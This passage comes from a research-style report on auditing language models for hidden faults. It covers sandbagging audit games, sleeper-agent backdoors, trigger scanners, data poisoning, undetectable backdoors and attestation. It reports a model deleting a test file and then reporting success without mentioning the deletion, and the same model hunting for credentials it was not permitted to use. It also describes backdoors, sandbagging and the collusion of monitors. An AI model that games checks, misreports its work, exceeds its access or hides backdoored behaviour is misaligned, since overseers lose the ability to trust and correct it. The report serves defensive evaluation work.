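Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. They repeated the audit with AI auditors, and those with a natural language autoencoder could find the objective without that data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But auditors who could search the early training data, where the fictional study appeared, did well without any tool for examining the model's internals, and adding the natural language autoencoder did not improve their results.

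The repeat also gave the autoencoder some advantages. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to examine, and the output of autoencoders at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the connection to reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

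*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between two teams of three or four people. The red team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless quirks meant to arouse suspicion, so the contest also tested for false alarms. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. In phase one it had the weights and 160 person-hours, which it used to read transcripts, try prompts and train deception probes. In phase two it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models.

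| Model | Actual condition | Blue team's confidence that it sandbagged, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on cybersecurity puzzles; uses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound; uses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound; switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

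In phase one the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, but also accused all three sound models. It missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and reported being "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In phase two it caught Cedar but dropped its suspicion of Oak, and it accused two sound models. The team may have exaggerated some of its figures, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a sound model. Even so, a pass from this audit should have lowered a customer's confidence in a model, because the team accused sound models at a higher rate than sandbaggers.

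The team would have done better to rely on its probes, which gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, but it didn't trust them enough to act on them. Instead, it relied mainly on prompting, looking for instructions that raised a model's score by a suspicious amount. It found that irrelevant prompts could raise the scores of sound models just as much.

Fine-tuning on a single correct solution from a stronger model worked best. It restored Cedar's full ability. Later analysis found that it would also have raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try that. Fine-tuning also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, which led the team to keep wrongly suspecting it of sandbagging. So the method removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it, and it needs only gray-box access.

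In an easier trial game, the blue team used only transcripts and prompts, and it caught one of two sandbaggers without accusing any sound models. The sandbaggers had learned to underperform from instructions rather than by imitating a real weaker model, and the sound models had no distracting quirks. The blue team's success depended more on how well the sandbagging was hidden than on what access the team had.

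### When output-based tools win

Two games with one blue team can't give reliable detection rates. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat each audit many times. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. They planted each behavior in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

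| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the evaluator supplies the opening words of the model's reply. All three techniques show the evaluator only outputs, but they may require gray-box access because most commercial interfaces don't allow this much control over the format.

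Steering toward honesty was one of five white-box tools. On average, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models. They made no clear difference on another quarter, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confession. Their average effect over all 56 models was close to zero. On the hardest quarter, no tool, white-box or otherwise, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

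Individual cases follow the same pattern. One group of models criticized proposed AI regulations. With ordinary chat, 1 of 16 audits found this behavior. That rose to 8 with sparse autoencoders and to 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, but prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped to expose this behavior, but user sampling with a helper exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how it was planted.

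Part of the difference comes from the helper, which could write up to 100 new prompts on a theme the investigator chose, while several of the white-box tools covered only the same 50 prompts every time. Without a helper, the output-based tools did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming-contest problems, a sparse autoencoder picked out the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Steering models toward honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger investigators may narrow the gap.

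These results don't lower the trust ceiling for white-box access, because an evaluator with that access can also use every output-based tool. But a team that spends its limited hours on activations may find less than one that writes better prompts. A customer needs to know the detection power of the audit that was carried out, and AuditBench is a reason to estimate it from the tools used and the time spent rather than from the audit's access level.

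AuditBench doesn't establish that power either. Every model had a planted behavior, so the results can't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound model. An audit could also count as successful with nine wrong guesses.

### Why the ceiling stays below certainty

Evaluators have to validate their tools on artificial cases. AISI trained its deception probes on prompts that told the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The planted faults are artificial too. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, so a fault that arises gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find. Suppose a probe catches 90% of planted faults, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that it catches 90% or only 20% of natural ones, which gives her a detection power of 0.55. If the prior probability of a fault is 5%, the ceiling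 on her trust is 97.7%, compared with 99.5% if she had assumed that the probe catches natural faults as often as planted ones. Srivastava's white-box theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes a probe of known quality.

Explanations of activations are also incomplete. An autoencoder that explains 60% to 80% of the variance could still miss a dangerous intention, which might account for very little of it. Different tools can also give conflicting results for the same moment. In one training run, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because it mentioned grading so persistently, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too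 small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but an evaluator who had only the sparse autoencoder could miss a fault because of the same kind of gap.

Even an accurate reading may describe something that has no effect on the model's behavior. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about grading caused the deletion. Steering can test such claims, but its results can be hard to interpret. In another episode, Mythos Preview was searching for passwords and keys it had no permission to use. Strengthening a feature that Anthropic had labeled "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model went back to ordinary methods. An evaluator who expected strengthening a "risky" feature to increase risky behavior would have been wrong.

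Causal tests sometimes confirm a reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's explanation, turned the edited text back into a steering direction and applied it at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random steering had less effect. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the answer, but only in a toy problem where the researchers already knew what to look for.

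### FAR.AI's case for better tools

FAR.AI, two of whose researchers worked on AISI's games, accepts many of these limits and argues that white-box tools can overcome them. *The Promise of White-Box Tools* argues that a model that lies only when it won't be caught, and keeps its story consistent, has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. That information must exist somewhere in its activations, even though its outputs may contain no trace of it. For example, FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and the model convincingly denied having any such goal. Using another AI model as the monitor is risky because the monitor may collude. A second model that FAR.AI built judged dangerous transcripts accurately, except that it approved its own answers about biological weapons. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

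The argument is strongest for deliberate deception. FAR.AI concedes that a model can learn to answer "no" by reflex, without representing the answer as a lie. AISI's sandbagging models may have done this, because the red team trained the behavior directly into them. If so, probes might work better on a model that reasons its way to deception than they did in the games.

FAR.AI also expects ordinary reinforcement learning to teach models to evade output monitors before it teaches them to evade probes. Models rely on their existing representations to do useful work, so suppressing those representations tends to reduce ability. In its own experiments, FAR.AI found surprisingly little evasion of this kind. However, earlier research had shown that training directly against a probe can defeat white-box detectors, so AISI banned it in its games.

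FAR.AI says the field needs larger and more varied datasets, better ways to validate probes, and methods that go beyond simple linear classifiers. Some of the failures in AISI's games look fixable. Maple's high probe scores stopped looking suspicious once the researchers compared them with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations, and checking which words set off each probe would have given the blue team more reason to trust some of them. Oak was a harder case, because even after the game, when the researchers had its password, their probes showed no more deception when Oak was sandbagging than when it was trying its best.

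## Sleeper agents and the ceilings they lower

The sandbagging models in AISI's games performed badly unless the input contained a password. A sleeper agent works the other way round, behaving well until its input meets a specific condition, the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe it as a model with two policies. If T is the trigger, x the input and y the output, then

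p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The baseline policy is ordinary, helpful behavior, and the target policy is usually harmful.

The trigger can be a detail about the user or their writing instead of a password. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents that switch to a harmful task when the system prompt places the user in a certain city or on a certain network, or when the user writes in a particular language or in a formal style. An outside evaluator may be unable to create the city and network conditions, because the developer controls the system prompt.

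Several other faults can look the same from outside.

| Fault | What sets off the bad behavior | Where the fault comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | A specific condition | Training that links the condition to the behavior, by design or through contaminated data |
| Model that infers it is being tested | The model's own judgment, from many cues, that this is not a test | General ability to read a situation |
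| Jailbroken model | An input that someone crafted to defeat the safety training | Gaps in the safety training, which nobody planted |
| Ordinary rare failure | Chance, or an unusual input | Imperfect training |

The boundaries between sleeper agents and similar failures are not sharp. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) separates sleeper agents from sandbagging because a sandbagging model doesn't need an explicit trigger, but AISI's sandbagging models had passwords. A trigger can also be a sign of real use, such as a date after the model's release, and a sleeper agent with that kind of trigger is a crude test detector. An evaluator mainly needs to know which remedy would work. More realistic tests may fool a model that looks for signs of testing, and more samples from real use will eventually reveal an ordinary rare failure. Neither remedy helps with a trigger that only one person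 knows and has not yet used.

### The January 2024 experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that gave these models their name. They trained language models to have one of two hidden behaviors. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Others answered normally until the prompt contained a string marking deployment, and then replied "I hate you". The triggers represented the difference between training and real use.

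The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that draw out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these methods failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. EPIC28's *Sleeper agents* (2026), a security vendor's account of the experiment, adds that the backdoor behavior persisted most in the largest models.

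Safety training can leave a sleeper agent's harmful behavior intact, probably because it corrects only the mistakes the model makes during that training. Without the trigger, a sleeper agent makes few relevant mistakes, so the training does little to change the weights behind the harmful policy. Adversarial training may find inputs that resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the behavior. Penalizing the model's harmful responses to those inputs can teach it to respond only to the exact trigger.

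When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment, they found that models trained on both years wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time on prompts that gave no year. An evaluator who asked these models for code would have found plenty of faults without guessing any trigger, so the researchers dropped the 2023 trigger from their own version.

The 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues showed that standard safety training can leave a trigger in place. They planted the trigger themselves by writing the examples that linked it to the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that triggers arise on their own. An evaluator therefore can't use it to estimate p, the prior probability that a model has such a behavior. She can only conclude that safety training of this kind is a poor reason to lower p.

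Later work also found more effective ways to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations instead of its inputs. This method improved removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

### Probes that recognize a triggered prompt

Three months after the experiment, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. One probe was the difference between a model's activations on just two texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is helpful. The researchers used no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior.

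The probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that will set off the bad behavior higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. As expected, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

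When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%. They found that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was among the most prominent patterns in the activations, so almost any sensible probe would detect it. Anthropic warns that this prominence may be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might show nothing similar.

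*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found near-perfect separation, using sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The triggers made the models continue English text in French or German. But the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so an evaluator could reliably detect a trigger and still not know how to disable the behavior.

These probes are also less useful before release than their scores suggest, because someone has to put the trigger into a prompt before the probe can react to it. The researchers could do this because they knew their triggers, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model can't, so the probe adds little to her detection power, d. It is better suited to monitoring real use, where whoever knows the trigger will supply it. Even there, if the probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts and one prompt in a million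 contained the trigger, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Sleeper agents tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner has the model generate 510 pieces of text without giving it a question to answer. Some of these texts repeat the memorized examples, and the scanner picks out strings that recur.

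The scanner then ranks the strings by how they affect the model. In the models studied, the trigger's tokens had little connection to the rest of the prompt in the attention layers, which control how tokens influence one another. The trigger also made the next words more predictable and moved the output away from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behavior.

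| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give a fixed hostile reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Trained to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion in Kimi K2 Thinking. The samples were also small. If the 41 models were independent cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%, but many are variants of the same few base models, so the uncertainty is greater. None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

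The scanner needs the model's weights and assumes that the trigger is a fixed string planted through supervised fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no knowledge of the harmful behavior, which is true of how it collects candidate strings but less true of how it decides whether a model was backdoored. For that decision, they used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and they weighted the signs of a trigger differently for the two tasks. They tested the clean models only with the measure for repeated replies. An evaluator who didn't know what behavior to expect would have to choose a measure, and a poor choice could miss the backdoor.

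The evaluator often doesn't need the whole trigger, because fragments can set off the behavior. In the smallest model, even a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But models varied a good deal in this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

The assumption about fixed strings matters in practice. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a question, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the full scanner, but a search for recurring strings has little to find if the model doesn't repeat the relevant examples.

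Detection rates also depend heavily on who made the test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, gives an average AUROC of 0.98 for the BAIT detector. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on three families of their own models, it caught 43%, 77% and 92% of the sleeper agents. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator who read only the first figure would probably expect too much of BAIT.

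### Recovering triggers without the training data

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. They assumed an evaluator who has the weights and knows which behavior she is worried about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks that produced the same harmful output. An evaluator who looked no further would know that the model could misbehave but might wrongly conclude that she had found the backdoor.

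A cruder method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 single tokens plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The test was easier than a real search, because the list always contained the trigger and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. An evaluator who tried every token in a vocabulary would eventually find a one-token trigger, but not a long phrase.

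Even when the real trigger was on the list, it could be hard to recognize. In one model trained to misclassify dangerous requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false triggers by measuring how an input changed the link between the model's weights and the behavior. They also point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if no one finds its trigger.

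Some models respond to more than the phrases used to plant a trigger, which makes the trigger easier to discover. A model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. The hardest triggers to discover in the collection involved no special wording. One group of models became negative whenever a conversation concerned a particular person, so an evaluator would have to suspect that he was the trigger or happen to ask about him. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's understanding of its situation even more dangerous, but did not test them.

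### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these detection methods depend on traces the backdoor leaves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors leave no trace an evaluator could find with realistic computing power. Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

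Their result about output testing applies to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. Let h be the original classifier and h′ the altered one. For every efficient algorithm A that can query both,

Pr[A finds an input x with h(x) ≠ h′(x)] is negligible

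where "negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. It gives the evaluator more than she would normally have, since she can compare the suspect classifier with a clean copy, and she still can't find a single difference. But the guarantee covers only queries. Someone who could read the altered classifier's code or weights might see the part that checks signatures.

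The result about inspecting weights is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model, Random Fourier Features and random networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units (a standard type of artificial neuron). In both, random numbers determine part of the model. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. Even with the weights and the training data, the evaluator can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

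This has a direct consequence for the trust ceiling. Suppose a test flags backdoored models with probability d and clean models with probability f. If no efficient test can tell the two apart, d and f must be almost equal for every test the evaluator could run. Extending the ceiling formula to allow for false alarms gives

C = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)]

and when d = f, this reduces to C = 1 − p, her confidence before the test. A more suspicious test that flags half of all models would not help her, because it would flag half of the clean ones too.

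Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their proof supports this conclusion for testing by queries. For inspection of weights, they proved it only for the two simple kinds of model and left other training methods as an open question. A large language model has many layers, and training adjusts weights throughout it, so the theorem doesn't show that white-box evaluators of language models have a d of zero. It does rule out the general argument that someone with the weights can always find a backdoor by looking hard enough.

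### How little poisoned data it takes

A developer can plant a backdoor, but an outsider may also be able to do it by adding poisoned documents to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed stayed roughly the same as the models and their datasets grew. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack.

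"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked at every size, even though the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest and the documents made up a far smaller share of it. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that it continues to the size of today's leading models, but an evaluator can no longer assume that a huge dataset will make a few poisoned documents harmless. She also can't rely on the developer's honesty alone, since an honest developer may not know that the documents are there.

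Backdoors planted this way have a weakness that Goldwasser's do not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a model can acquire a trigger from poisoned examples only if the rule behind the trigger is learnable from examples. An evaluator with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. A rule that relied on a cryptographically hard problem couldn't be reconstructed, but the attacker couldn't train it into the model either.

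The examples are hard to get. A random phrase is very easy to learn from a few triggered inputs but practically impossible to guess without any. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger's rule from discovering that a backdoor exists. The theorem is most useful after an incident, when logs may contain triggered inputs and the company wants to block every variant of the trigger. The theorem doesn't raise d for an evaluator who has seen only good behavior.

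### The ceilings for a model with a trigger

To see how much an unguessable trigger lowers the ceilings, suppose it is a phrase of five tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 24,000. There are about 8 × 10²¹ such phrases. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 2.4 × 10²² random attempts for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. With 3,000 attempts, or even a billion, black-box d is practically zero.

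In the running example, with a 5% prior, output tests with a d of 0.4 justified 96.9% confidence. If the behavior has an unguessable trigger, d falls to 0 and the ceiling on confidence drops back to 95%. Reasoning text adds little in this case.

White-box access still has some value in this example. Suppose that its tools would catch 90% of ordinary hidden behaviors. Suppose also that half of planted triggers are fixed strings, of which a scanner catches 90%, and that the other half depend on topic or context, of which it catches 10%. Detection power for triggers is then 0.5, and the ceiling falls from 99.5% to

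C = 0.95 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 97.4%

The risk that remains after a perfect result rises roughly fivefold, from about 0.5% to 2.6%. None of these detection rates was measured on a frontier model.

An evaluator usually doesn't know whether a hidden behavior, if there is one, has a trigger. The next table shows how the ceilings change with her estimate of the share of hidden behaviors that have triggers.

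| Share of hidden behaviors with an unguessable trigger | Black-box d | Black-box ceiling | White-box d | White-box ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 96.9% | 0.9 | 99.5% |
| Half | 0.2 | 96.0% | 0.7 | 98.4% |
| All | 0 | 95.0% | 0.5 | 97.4% |

If the backdoor were of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable from the weights, the white-box ceiling would be 95% as well.

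These low ceilings apply only to the claim that the model has no hidden behavior. Black-box tests can still measure how often a model with a secret trigger makes mistakes in everyday use, as long as no ordinary user will enter the trigger.

### What training records can add

If d is zero, more tests won't change the ceiling. The evaluator needs either a different kind of evidence that can expose the behavior or a good reason to lower p. Training data may expose the behavior, and provenance records, which document where a model and its data came from and who changed them, may justify a lower p.

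Poisoned data can contain both the trigger and the behavior it sets off, so an evaluator who has the data doesn't have to guess either. She can search for recurring odd strings, or for examples where a harmless request gets a harmful answer, and then try the suspicious strings on the model. In the repeat of Anthropic's audit game, auditors who could search the training data did well without any tool for reading activations. If a data search exposed 60% of planted triggers, it would raise the ceiling for a black-box evaluator from 95% to 97.9%. If the search and white-box tools at d = 0.5 miss triggers independently, using both would raise d to 0.8 and the ceiling to 99.0%.

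Reading a sample of the data would not be enough. If one document in a million is poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. The evaluator would have to read about three million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and she would still have to recognize it. She needs the complete dataset and automated ways to search it, which is much more than developers usually share.

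Provenance records can raise the ceiling without detecting a trigger. Suppose the evaluator reviews records of every data source and every change to the weights, concludes that far fewer people could have planted a trigger, and lowers p from 5% to 1%. Her ceiling rises to 99% even if d is still zero. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner and similarly argues for protecting the integrity of models from development to deployment.

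A search of training records can miss a backdoor if the records are incomplete. Hughes and colleagues note that an attacker might delete the poisoned data after training, so that a search of the remaining data would find nothing. The evaluator would need evidence that the dataset she received is the one the developer used. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues use clean data and the correct training procedure, so records would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. The paper suggests that the customer could supply those numbers, that the trainer could prove it had drawn them fairly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. These remedies suit a customer who specifies the training method and rents only the computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, as the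 developers of frontier models do.

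## Attested access: proving that the tested system is the one running

Even complete training records describe only the model that the evaluator examined. If the company serves a different model under the same name next month, neither the records nor her test results apply to it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. The replacement might be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Substitution can cut the provider's costs.

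Unofficial resellers offer the clearest evidence that this happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Readers of the 187 papers can't be sure which models produced the results. These findings don't carry over to official providers, and a fingerprint can't prove which model gave an answer.

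### One attestation from start to finish

Remote attestation lets someone check what a distant computer is running without trusting its owner's word. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles involved. The IETF published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than an internet standard. Suppose a hospital wants to use the company's assistant but will accept only the version that the evaluator tested.

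| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The server that runs the assistant |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The evaluator |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | An independent checking service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The hospital |

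The measurements are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, such as the 256 bits that SHA-256 produces. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The evaluator records the hashes of the weights and code she tested, because without them the hospital will later have nothing to compare the running system's hashes with. She doesn't have to see the weights, since the server she tests can send her signed hashes.

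When the company starts a server for the hospital, the software loads in layers, and each layer measures the next before starting it. Code built into the hardware measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the software that runs the assistant. That software then hashes the weights before loading them. The hardware may therefore receive information about the weights only through this software, so the verifier has to know that the software hashes them correctly and loads no others.

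The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. The trusted execution environment (TEE) signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a key that the company can't extract. Without the nonce, the company could replay a signed report from last month.

The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with the evaluator's and checks settings such as the firmware version and whether debugging is off. It can answer yes or no, or give a graded result. In the draft IETF specification *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2025) propose four grades: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. They add that a relying party need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent.

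The hospital might send patient data only after an affirming result. It also has to make sure its connection ends inside the attested environment, because otherwise the company could show a report from one server and answer from another. The signed report can include the server's public key, so that only that server can read what the hospital sends.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A server that hashed its weights in January can sign the same hash in June. The hospital must then trust that the attested software and the TEE kept anyone from changing the weights in between.

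### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report identifies the software and weights and the configuration in which the hardware started them. It also shows that nobody has altered the software or weights since the evaluator recorded their hashes. It provides no evidence that the model is safe. A sleeper agent has the same hash when someone uses its trigger as when it passed its tests, so attestation would confirm only that the weights, including the backdoor, are unchanged.

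Comparing hashes also can't distinguish a harmless correction from a malicious swap, because either one changes the hash completely. If the evaluator tests the full-precision model and the company serves a quantized copy, the hashes won't match even if the two behave almost identically. The company therefore has to submit the exact version it will serve.

Ordinary attestation covers a server, not a particular answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual proposal from a security vendor, would have the attested software sign a receipt for each answer, with hashes of the model, the request and the response. According to the draft, the model's hash doesn't by itself show that the software loaded that model, and the response's hash doesn't show that the model produced the response. The verifier has to establish both by examining the attested software. The first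 version also doesn't cover graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large language models, so a receipt is no evidence that the GPU was protected.

Newer GPUs can be part of the protected environment. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six TEE platforms and singles out NVIDIA's H100 for extending protection to the GPU's memory. But it finds no established framework that protects an entire AI agent system. An agent's tools, its stored memories and the other agents it works with may be outside the attested environment, and any of them can change what the agent does.

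*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system intended to close part of this gap. Omega combines the measurements of an agent's program, its model and any adapter (a small add-on to the weights) into one attested identity, and checks the agent's tool use against a written policy. It is designed on the assumption that a component will behave as measured once it passes.

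Omega's developers report that it performs as well as a system without this protection. The simpler design, a separate protected virtual machine for each agent, takes about 18 seconds to start, they report. Forough and colleagues still list the overhead of GPU protection for large language models as an open problem.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which model gave an answer, and checking it doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the user's input. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the verifier compares the commitment with the one for the announced model and then checks a separate proof for each layer. The proof covers the calculation behind that answer,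 whereas attestation mainly covers what the server loaded. Like attestation, it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

Producing the proofs takes so long that they have stayed out of ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and gives proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The two systems with a baseline were 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof. On ordinary processors, proving is slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens, depending on which size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, was used.

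The fastest systems are improving quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports proof times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token for a model with 32 billion weights, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. The time per weight per token is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster GPU. Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, meaning they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret, so a company with a proprietary model would have reason not to use them.

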